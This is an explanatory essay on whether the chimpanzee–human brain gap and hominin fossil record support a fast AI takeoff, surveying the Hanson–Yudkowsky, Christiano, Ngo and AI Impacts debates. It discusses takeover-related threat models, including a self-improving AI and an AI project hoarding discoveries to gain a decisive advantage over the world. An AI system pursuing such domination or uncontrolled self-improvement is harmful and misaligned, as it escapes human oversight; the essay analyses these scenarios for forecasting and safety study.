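# Chimpanzees, Neanderthals and AI takeoff: what human evolution shows about brains and technology

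## The argument from human evolution to AI takeoff

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has largely the same parts. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while humans have built cities, vaccines and spacecraft. A modest difference in brains thus accompanies an enormous difference in technology, and since at least 2008 AI forecasters have asked whether machines could repeat the pattern. If a somewhat bigger and better brain was enough to get from twig tools to spacecraft, then somewhat more computing power, or a somewhat better design, might take AI from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

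The argument has four steps:

1. The brains of humans and chimpanzees differ modestly.
2. What the two species have achieved differs hugely.
3. The difference in brains caused the difference in achievement.
4. AI development resembles human evolution closely enough for the same thing to happen again.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes a current version of the argument. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They note that human and chimpanzee brains both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module. They acknowledge some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans, but say the main difference in gross anatomy is size. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually,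 yet a giant gap in ability opened between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect and argue that "if it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too." They compare it to nuclear fission, in which a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces on average even slightly less than one new neutron, and keeps growing if it produces more than one, although the underlying physics is the same.

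A factor of three or four is small by the standards of AI. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, roughly a thousandfold increase over GPT-2 in four years. But step three depends on whatever carried humans over the threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what that was. They suggest communication, abstract thought, something nobody has noticed, or a mixture.

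AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, splits this argument into two in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind). The first, "hominid variation", is only the observation that humans vastly outdid relatives at a small evolutionary distance. The second, "brain scaling", adds that brain size was the main cause, so more hardware should bring disproportionately better AI. The group accepts neither as it stands. Human success may owe more to groups than to individuals, through inventions such as language, which would weaken step three. Evolution also selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not for the ability to build spacecraft, and by that measure it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominins (the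 species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee lineage). The AI researcher Paul Christiano bases a reply to step four on this second point.

### Takeoff, discontinuity and decisive advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Later writers often call a takeoff of a few years "slow", so the word is unclear without a stated duration. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, even the continuous takeoff that Christiano defends is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

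Bostrom also proposed a simple equation for the speed, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The argument uses human evolution as evidence about recalcitrance, the denominator. If a brain three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's was enough for a technological civilization, recalcitrance near the human level looks low. In the terms of the evolutionary debate, the returns on cognition look high near that level, meaning that a given increase in brain size or improvement in design yields a lot of extra ability or success.

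A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress well above what its past trend would predict. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to make the same gain. Ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years' worth are rare in the history of technology, and the group had verified only around five of them.

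A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one group or system to displace or dominate all its rivals. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the rivals at the time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that could have been sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

People often confuse these ideas, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is an attempt to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast. The chess jump was a discontinuity, but it didn't give anyone power over anything. A takeoff could also be short without any discontinuity. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each advance would come slightly sooner than the last, and the whole takeoff might be over within months even though no single step breaks the trend.

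There is more disagreement about whether a decisive advantage requires a discontinuity. AI Impacts thinks it arguably does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that it does not, starting from Christiano's own picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution run ten to a hundred times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have beaten the entire world of thirty years before. If history ran ten to a hundred times faster, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. An AI project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could hoard its own discoveries while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo put the chance that some single project or AI gets into this position at 30 percent or more. The historical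 evidence for that estimate is weak. He says he is no historian, and he notes that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Even so, he is right that smooth growth is logically compatible with domination by one party.

Human evolution can be strong evidence that AI would eventually gain a large lead but weak evidence about how many months that would take. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving hominin, which looks like a decisive advantage, although how far modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance is disputed. Yet our species had existed for nearly 200,000 years before the Neanderthals were gone, which is quick for evolution but far slower than a takeoff of days or months.

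### Three candidate causes

According to step three, brains made the difference. Brain size is the obvious explanation, but the cause may instead be brain architecture, meaning how a brain is organized (its regions, wiring, cell types and development). It could also lie outside the brain, in accumulated culture and the number of people who carry it. Researchers call culture cumulative when people have improved their knowledge and techniques over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Population is grouped with culture because a larger population has more inventors and more people to remember each technique.

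Humans differ from chimpanzees in all three, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. The causes may not even be separable. The growth of hominin brains relative to bodies sped up over time. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that this acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains and richer social life, culture, technology or language drove one another.

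If humans developed advanced technology because of their brain size, the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, which developers can buy. If the cause was brain architecture, the equivalent is a better design, and nobody knows how far off that is. If the cause was culture, the analogy is weaker, because AI systems that learn from human writing start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this in *If Anyone Builds It*, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AIs had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They answer that some other missing capability, such as long-term memory, could still produce a jump once developers add it.

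### Brain volumes from the common ancestor to the present

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six to seven million years ago, so the transition from chimpanzees to humans that debates about AI often mention never happened. The date is uncertain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* uses 7.43 million. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to change since the split, so a living chimpanzee is only a stand-in for the ancestor.

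As far as brain size goes, it may be a slightly generous one. *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil from Chad about seven million years old that many researchers place on the human side of the split, had a brain of 360–370 ml, according to Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The chimpanzee average today is 405 ml. (If the genomic date is right, *Sahelanthropus* is too old to be a hominin at all.)

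The gap between two living species looks large partly because the species between them have died out, and fossils fill in much of it. The volumes and fossil dates below are from Tattersall and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

| Species | When it lived | Mean brain volume | Multiple of chimpanzee | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 405 ml | 1.0 | not given |
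| *Australopithecus afarensis* | About 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 1.1 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | About 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 2.4 | 15 |
| Neanderthal | About 175,000 years ago, perhaps earlier, to about 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 3.5 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene (before the end of the last ice age) | From about 230,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 3.7 | 29 |
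| *Homo sapiens*, living | Today | 1,330 ml | 3.3 | Over 500 |

The *Homo erectus* row depends on which fossils are assigned to that species. Many researchers also include East African fossils up to nearly two million years old, but Tattersall and colleagues classify these separately. Four such skulls from the Turkana region of Kenya have an average brain volume of only 825 ml.

Most of the growth in hominin brain size came late. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which covers 193 fossils, shows that brain volumes grew slowly, staying near or below 500 ml, until about two million years ago and then climbed in *Homo*. But *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, still had a brain of around 430 ml some 100,000 years ago. Living people also have brains about 11 percent smaller, on average, than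 Pleistocene members of our species, who had no writing, metal or farms.

Brains rot, so all the fossil figures come from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of a skull. Some form naturally when sediment fills the braincase and hardens. Researchers make others, formerly in plaster and now usually from CT scans. The choice of method can change the result. One skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital extraction. Tattersall and colleagues suspect that damage to the specimen is generally a bigger source of error. When a row of the table has four skulls, either kind of error could shift the mean.

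An endocast shows a brain's outer shape and, fairly reliably, its volume, but very little about its organization. Membranes cushion the living brain and keep its folds from pressing clearly into the bone, so the pattern of folds and grooves on a fossil brain is still debated, according to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*. Wiring and cell types leave no direct trace. The fossil record can therefore test the size explanation much better than the architecture explanation, and it would be easy to mistake this for evidence that size was what mattered.

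Raw volume has another problem. Big animals have big brains, and an elephant's is much larger than a human's without any elephant having built a rocket. The usual correction is the encephalization quotient:

encephalization quotient = measured brain size ÷ brain size expected for an animal of that body size

The expected brain size comes from a curve fitted across many species, so it depends on which curve researchers choose. For fossils, the calculation also requires a body weight, which is usually unknown. Correcting for body size makes the early brain growth somewhat less impressive. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, hominin brains at first grew largely in step with bodies and expanded more independently only in the last 500,000 years.

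Püschel and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to handle these uncertainties. They assembled 285 cranial capacities and 431 body-mass estimates, and ran each model 1,000 times with varying dates, body weights and family trees. Between species, larger bodies went with larger brains. Within a species, body mass made no detectable difference, but relative brain size rose over time, and rose faster in later species. Tattersall and colleagues, who work mostly from uncorrected volumes, instead see long stretches of little change, with most increases arriving alongside new species. So even the claim that brains grew gradually is less settled than the threshold argument implies.

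### What each comparison holds constant

We can separate the effects of brain size, brain architecture and culture only in cases where at least one of them stays constant. Experiments comparing apes with small children come closest to excluding accumulated culture, though even a two-year-old has had two years of people talking to it. Brain size varied widely over the three million years of the stone tool record, so we can check whether tools changed when brain size did.

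Tattersall and colleagues find no real difference in brain volume between Neanderthals and Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, and think this probably still holds after allowing for body size. If the two differed in what they could make or how they fared, brain volume is a poor explanation, and the difference has to come from brain architecture, culture, population size or luck.

Modern humans had nearly the same brain size and architecture before and after the start of farming, while their culture and population changed enormously. The two periods can be compared by innovation rate, the number of lasting new techniques that appear per unit of time. Small or isolated groups of modern humans allow the reverse comparison, because their brains stay the same while their population shrinks or loses contact with others, and techniques may disappear. All of these cases bear on step three. Step four needs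 a separate comparison, between what evolution was selecting for and what AI developers are trying to build.

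## What the human–chimpanzee gap is said to show about takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in June 2011 they debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast takeoff in which an AI improves itself. Among other things, the two men disagreed about why humans had outgrown chimpanzees.

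### Shared knowledge or better minds

Hanson attributed the human–chimpanzee gap to shared knowledge. Readers who discussed the 2011 debate in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* mention his opinion that social skills separated humans from chimpanzees. *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message, gives a general principle behind this view. It treats an AI's code as one part of a larger system of improvement, just as the genetic code is one part of natural selection, and culture and beliefs are one part of how humans improve. When knowledge builds up in many small, compatible pieces, the largest system in which it accumulates grows. On this view, human society outgrew the chimpanzees, and an individual human brain is one contributor to that society.

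*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, describes Hanson as expecting something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would make others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. This gradual process could still become fast. Hanson, who also studied past changes in economic growth, thought the world economy might eventually take between a month and a year to double. But he expected the economy to speed up as a whole, with any one AI being just one more contributor and none getting far ahead of the rest.

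Yudkowsky thought that better minds had made the difference. In *Surprised by Brains*, one of his posts from 2008, a Believer and a Skeptic debate whether the newly evolved brain will ever achieve much. The Skeptic argues that natural selection takes millions of years to find anything, that brains have no obvious reason to do better, and that hominins have so far produced only handaxes. He reasons carefully from the precedents he has, but his prediction turns out to be badly wrong. A comment under *How is this not a surface analogy?* applies the same view to AI, predicting that the explosion will come from rewritten "brainware" and, to a lesser extent, from better hardware. People can buy a computer mouse to work a little faster, but they can't install an improved cortical algorithm, so they couldn't use such improvements even if AIs traded them among themselves.

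Each forecast needs an assumption beyond its explanation of the gap. If shared knowledge made the difference, a lone AI without access to other people's discoveries would be less formidable than the moon landings might suggest. But to conclude that AI progress will be spread across the economy, Hanson must also assume that AI projects will share or sell what they find, and a project that hoards its discoveries, like the one Kokotajlo imagines, would violate that assumption. If better minds made the difference, better brain design once brought enormous gains, but Yudkowsky must also assume that an AI could find better designs for itself quickly.

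### Why the brain grew instead of shrinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his side of the dispute as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking ability to get more computing power or better algorithms, which increase that ability. The process stalls if each round of improvement yields much less than the last, and compounds otherwise. He looked to hominin evolution for evidence about which outcome is more likely.

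A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, by his figure, but he thought most of the difference between the species was "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lay in how the brain processes information. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of an *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. This is plausible, but the drawbacks of larger brains could also explain the delay. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make births difficult, so bigger brains may have been useful all along but rarely useful enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

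His main argument starts from the brain's energy use, which in humans is roughly 20 percent of the body's total. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should help reproduction about equally whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system, because otherwise selection would shift energy from one to the other. If a mutation gave the brain a better algorithm, it might do the same work on 19 percent. If thinking has sharply diminishing returns, the brain should then shrink and save the energy.

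Returns might diminish in two ways. Extra thinking might stop being useful, as it would for an animal that already outwits every deer it hunts. Or extra neurons might stop producing much extra thinking because some part of the brain scales badly. Yudkowsky illustrates the second possibility with meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes one unit of effort. The first hot dog also takes one unit, and each hot dog after that takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. Even if buns took no effort, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55.

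Hominin brains grew and used more energy to do more thinking. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can raise total spending on light because people get more light for their money. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile during hominin evolution, that larger brains yielded significantly more thinking, and that more thinking yielded significantly more offspring.

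We can most safely conclude that, while hominin brains were growing under selection, hominins with slightly larger brains must on average have left more offspring. But we can't tell from the growth that better algorithms caused it. A richer diet would make it easier to supply the brain with energy, and could enlarge it without any new algorithm. Competition between hominins could also enlarge the brain, if each had to outwit neighbours who were also getting cleverer. A little more intelligence would then lead to many more offspring, even if it added little to what a hominin could make or understand.

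Yudkowsky partly recognises this problem. He separates the *cognitive* return on brain size (how much more thinking a larger brain does) from the *fitness* return on cognition (how many more offspring the thinking brings). His example of extreme intelligence, the mathematician John von Neumann, had only one child. Natural selection acts only on the two returns combined, but the argument about AI depends on the first.

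This distinction matters most for recent evolution. Yudkowsky notes that some people have larger heads than average and did not kill their mothers at birth, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent evolution, and concedes in a footnote that the returns may have levelled off. By the reasoning he applies to earlier brain growth, this would be evidence of diminishing returns at about the human level, where an AI takeoff is supposed to begin. He can reply that only the fitness return fell, and that von Neumann's ability would be very useful to an AI project even if it brought no extra children. That may well be right, but it also weakens the inference from earlier growth, which may have come from a rising fitness return.

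Yudkowsky concedes that this evidence provides little quantitative information about the returns on brain size when the algorithms stay the same. It does rule out some pessimistic models, because the path from *Australopithecus* to humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. Large gains in intelligence therefore do not always require exponentially more hardware. Variation among living people adds little further evidence. He gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, which childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites might partly explain. A brain 25 percent larger than average is within the normal human range, so an increase of that size cannot be enough for superintelligence.

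Better hardware could also make better algorithms more valuable, just as a 1 percent improvement is worth a million dollars to a company worth a billion but not to one worth ten million. An AI design might therefore begin to improve itself rapidly simply because someone gave it vastly more computing power. Yudkowsky thought it was almost impossible to estimate how likely that is. He also thought no fixed amount of computing power could mark the threshold for rapid self-improvement, because every improvement in algorithms changes what a given amount can do.

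### How far could the returns have fallen?

A second argument in the same paper uses the timing of human evolution. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If improving a hominin mind had become ten times harder along the way, we might expect the second interval to be much longer than the first. He acknowledges that these are just three named points in the fossil record, and that nobody knows how much cognitive improvement each interval contained. But he answers that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain volumes all look as if they advanced at a steady or somewhat rising pace.

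Brains could have improved faster because selection on them strengthened, even if improvement wasn't getting easier. As hominins did more with their brains, differences in brains would have had more effect on who survived. Yudkowsky accepts that selection very probably strengthened in this way. Could that also have hidden a steep fall in returns, with the same amount of selection producing less and less improvement?

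He answers with two approximations from population genetics. Suppose that a mutation gives its bearers an average of 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every one that other members of the population have. A single new copy of it usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. It has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and if it does spread, this takes about

2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations,

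where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. In Yudkowsky's own example, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals.

The table assumes a population of 10,000. Its last column shows how many mutations could spread one after another in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split, or 240,000 generations of 25 years each.

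| Advantage *s* | Chance that a new copy spreads | Generations to spread | Mutations that could spread in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | About 1,800 | About 130 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | About 18,000 | About 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | About 184,000 | 1 |

When a mutation's advantage is ten times smaller, the mutation has to arise about ten times as often before one copy succeeds, and that copy takes ten times as long to spread. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on individual mutations can't have fallen very far, or hominin brains would have almost stopped improving.

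The numbers support a weaker version of this. A hundredfold fall in *s*, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, would have nearly halted any improvement that depended on earlier ones. A tenfold fall would have slowed evolution greatly but still left time for about a dozen successive steps. Mutations that don't depend on one another can also spread at the same time, so the total number of improvements could be much larger. Another complication is that *s* measures gains in offspring, not in intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that if hominins preferred even slightly cleverer mates, small gains in intelligence would have led to disproportionately large gains in offspring, an effect that doesn't apply to an AI working on protein folding.

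Some mutations are useful only once others have spread, which also helps him explain why human brains look so much like chimpanzee brains. If gene B is useful only to animals that already have gene A, selection can't do much with B until A is common, and it can't do much with a gene C that needs both until B is common too. Even very strong selection could not build a complicated new organ in a few hundred thousand generations, and would mostly adjust the old one instead.

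If hominins went through an exceptional amount of selection for intelligence, the large gap between humans and chimpanzees might be the ordinary result of a large amount of optimization. Yudkowsky makes this point and adds that *Homo erectus* and modern humans might then differ in mental design about as much as a mouse and *Australopithecus*. The gap would still be evidence against sharply diminishing returns. But it would give little support to the idea that a small change in design produced an enormous change in ability, which is the part of the argument that makes a sudden takeoff seem likely.

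### One species far ahead of the rest

Yudkowsky also argues that if improving a mind had sharply diminishing returns, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have had time to catch up. While hominins were slowly working out complex grammar, for instance, chimpanzees should have begun to use a simple protolanguage. Instead, one species dominates in intelligence, unlike a trait such as poison, which many species have.

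Chimpanzees would be catching up with humans only if selection favored the same abilities in them, and a chimpanzee can thrive in a forest without evolving even the beginnings of grammar. A gap would appear between a species under strong selection for language and one under little such selection whether the returns were rising, steady or falling.

The hominins are a better test because they evolved under more similar pressures, and until fairly recently they included species nearly equal to ours. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared. An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen several hominin species and would have had trouble predicting which would prevail. We may be the only one left because of how intelligence evolves, but it may also be because of what happened to the others. A leader that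 removes its rivals will end up far ahead even if its own progress is slowing.

### From evolution to an AI that improves itself

Yudkowsky extends his account of hominin evolution to AI by changing the source of improvement. Natural selection acted on hominin minds from outside, and he thinks roughly constant pressure produced roughly steady gains. An AI that improves itself supplies its own pressure, which increases as the AI becomes smarter.

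A simple model shows the difference. Let *I* be intelligence and *c* the gain from each unit of optimization. With a constant outside push of one unit,

d*I*/d*t* = *c*,

so intelligence rises in a straight line. If the push is proportional to intelligence itself, then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 ÷ *c* units of time. With a large *c* the doubling time might be a day, and with a small one it might be a century. Steady returns in evolution would therefore be evidence that a self-improving AI speeds up, but they would not tell us how long a takeoff lasts.

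Yudkowsky adds another premise to narrow this down: any given improvement should be easier for engineers than for natural selection. Evolution cannot plan, so it has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, while an engineer can imagine a finished wheel and work toward it. He also thinks human minds leave plenty of room for improvement (most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads) and sees no reason for the difficulty to rise steeply just past the human level. These points are reasonable, but evolution took millions of years, and a process could be much faster than that and still take longer than a weekend. Yudkowsky also admits that natural selection has a large head start.

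The paper also considers whether humans' advantage came largely from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge. If so, there would be no reason to expect an AI to repeat that gain.

### Christiano's objection

For years people continued to cite evolution as the standard evidence for a sudden takeoff. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* still describes it that way, then discusses a then-recent challenge to it, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano argued for a slow takeoff on the grounds that people generally build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, and slightly worse versions of very powerful AI would already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

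Chimpanzees are a difficult case for this view because they look like a slightly worse version of humans but have achieved almost nothing by comparison. Christiano's reply has become known as the changing selection pressures argument. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave it that name in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes the reply at length.

Christiano replies that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities needed to build a technological civilization. Chimpanzees' success depends only a little on their ability to design tools, do science or accumulate culture, so it would be unsurprising if simple changes could make them much better at these things. Later, these skills became more useful, and selection began to favour them.

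Christiano also answers the objection that evolution always selects for reproductive success and that humans have clearly succeeded. He replies that evolution can't select for skills on the basis of their future value to distant descendants, and that it acts mostly through individuals, while much of the benefit of intelligence goes to groups. A hominin who teaches a useful technique to the next generation may help the group a lot but gain little personally. He concludes that traits change smoothly while evolution is selecting for them and can change very abruptly when it isn't.

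AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly. He expects an AI with about as much brain as a chimpanzee to be nothing like a chimpanzee, because all of that brain would be devoted to work people care about. He has said that such a system would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. In an interview, he called it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outperform humans in those fields.

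AI Impacts makes a more cautious version of the same prediction. If someone optimized for human-like success, it should be possible to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. The group also disputes the idea that extra hardware will produce a jump. If adding hardware is a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers will have been adding it all along, and will already be using enormous amounts when AI approaches the human level. There would be a sudden jump only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for example because someone found a much better algorithm. AI Impacts says it could change its mind if, among other things, individual humans were radically superior to apes on particular cognitive measures that evolution might plausibly have been selecting for.

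If Christiano is right about what evolution was selecting for, the abrupt rise of humans is not good evidence that intelligence itself improves in jumps. It isn't evidence that AI will improve smoothly either. He bases that prediction on a separate premise, that technologies usually improve gradually when many people are working hard on them.

Christiano also limits how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the probability that his story about selection is true if intelligence does not inherently come in jumps. His story would account for the abrupt rise of humans, so the chance of seeing such a rise in a world without inherent jumps is at least *p*. In a world with inherent jumps, the chance is at most 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the rise can therefore multiply the odds in favour of inherent jumps by at most 1 ÷ *p*. For someone who starts with a 20 percent chance of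 inherent jumps, or odds of one to four, the human case can raise that chance to at most 33 percent if *p* is one half, and at most 83 percent if *p* is 5 percent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how plausible Christiano's story would have seemed to someone who didn't need it to explain the rise of humans.

### Would people overlook what evolution overlooked?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asks why AI researchers should be expected to do better than evolution if evolution did miss something simple for a very long time. He divides Christiano's argument into two questions: whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He puts the probability of a yes at about 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, and calls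 these estimates very rough.

On the first question, he offers three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal whose other abilities are not nearly human (40 percent). It may be useful but not directly selected for (45 percent). Or it may be too complex for such an animal to acquire (15 percent). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well.

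Simple arithmetic favours the first explanation, that the jump came from the nature of culture and not from an oversight by evolution. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, the first mistake comes, on average, at learner number 1 ÷ (1 − *q*). Raising *q* from 90 to 95 percent moves that mistake from the 10th learner to the 20th. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture abruptly more useful. One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Fishing may become teachable long before house-building, in which case the number of teachable skills would rise gradually. Ngo accepted this as a good point.

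On the second question, Ngo thinks people could easily spend a long time looking in the wrong direction. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

Ngo gives three reasons why AI might be worse than other technologies in this respect. First, computing power gets cheaper every year. If new ideas are mainly ways to use computing power, an idea that arrives late will have much more of it to use and will cause a bigger jump. Second, researchers don't understand the details of the networks they train, so they may miss important facts about them. Third, and closest to the evolutionary case, developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want, and may instead train AI on whatever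 is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over. He cites GPT-3 as an example. Developers would then want useful AI, but their training process would select for something else, much as evolution did.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He thought the disagreement was about what the search aims for, and that Ngo was wrong to frame it as whether humans search more cleverly than evolution. He gave the analogy of someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. The physicist will learn algebra much faster than other beginners, and a graph of his algebra ability will show a sudden jump. Nobody would say he had overlooked algebra until then, because he had been trying to learn physics. Even if people searched as badly as evolution, Shah would expect fairly continuous progress as long as they kept judging their AI systems by usefulness.

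He also asked whether a single monkey that acquired a little proto-culture through a mutation would have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favored the mutation, however valuable culture might eventually be to monkeys as a whole. This seems to me the most useful question in the exchange because it has a factual answer, at least in principle.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization. He asked whether the monkeys would get there more smoothly than our ancestors did. Shah thought they would, if the breeders could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly toward no.

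The debate didn't settle much. One commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and found only a 15 percent chance that both parts of Christiano's argument held, which seemed to call for a big shift toward a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that his essay was a reply to a reply to one supporting argument, and that each layer left less room for changing one's mind about the original claim. Readers also disagreed about whether simple changes to chimpanzees would count for Christiano or against him. (If simple changes exist, evolution may have missed them because it was selecting for other things, but AI researchers may also stumble on their equivalent one afternoon.)

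Shah seems right that a stable target matters more than skill in searching. Ngo's third reason is still a serious problem for Shah's argument, because a company can judge its products by usefulness while its training process rewards a rough substitute for usefulness. How much damage this does depends on how often developers test the product and correct the process. Ngo also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in AI. A wild animal must do everything for itself, but people can do whatever an AI can't yet do, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can already be valuable.

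### Yudkowsky and Christiano on chimpanzees, 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued in an online chat. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but much less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. He offered this as a counterexample to the idea that a slightly worse mind has only a slightly smaller impact.

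Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not been selecting for spacecraft, and thought this made the human case more striking. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominins had produced brains that could also handle nuclear physics. He argued that because natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a very wide range of new abilities at once. An AI project might come across a similar addition. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by reasoning that AI differs from evolution, so perhaps the jump won't happen, and we may therefore go back to expecting smooth progress. He replied to Christiano's limit on what the human case can teach by saying that theories built to excuse a few inconvenient facts often have low prior probabilities.

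Human evolution shows that minds with very general abilities are possible and that an undirected process can produce them from something like an ape. Yudkowsky's further claim that the addition to the ape mind was small is less certain. It may have involved few genes, but he allowed in his 2013 paper that hominin brains had undergone so much selection that the difference in mental design might be very large. He would also need to show that AI developers will reach the decisive addition before less general systems have changed the world. Evolution produced animals that were close to humans in design and almost useless for engineering, but it did not select them for usefulness.

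Yudkowsky conceded that we should expect generality to develop at least somewhat differently when people are aiming for it, and he found it very plausible that the first AI with human-like generality would have a less sophisticated brain than a chimpanzee's. But he denied that this would make takeoff slow, since such a system might already have skills no primate ever had, and its owners could give it a hundred times more computing power.

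The chat then turned to AI that helps with AI research. Christiano expected poor coding assistants at first, then better ones, until AI contributed as much as human researchers. He guessed that AI would then take about a year, not weeks, to double its impact. He said that expecting AI to overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in seconds was like predicting that cultural evolution would start out infinitely fast. Culture, he thought, must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominin history that had happened.

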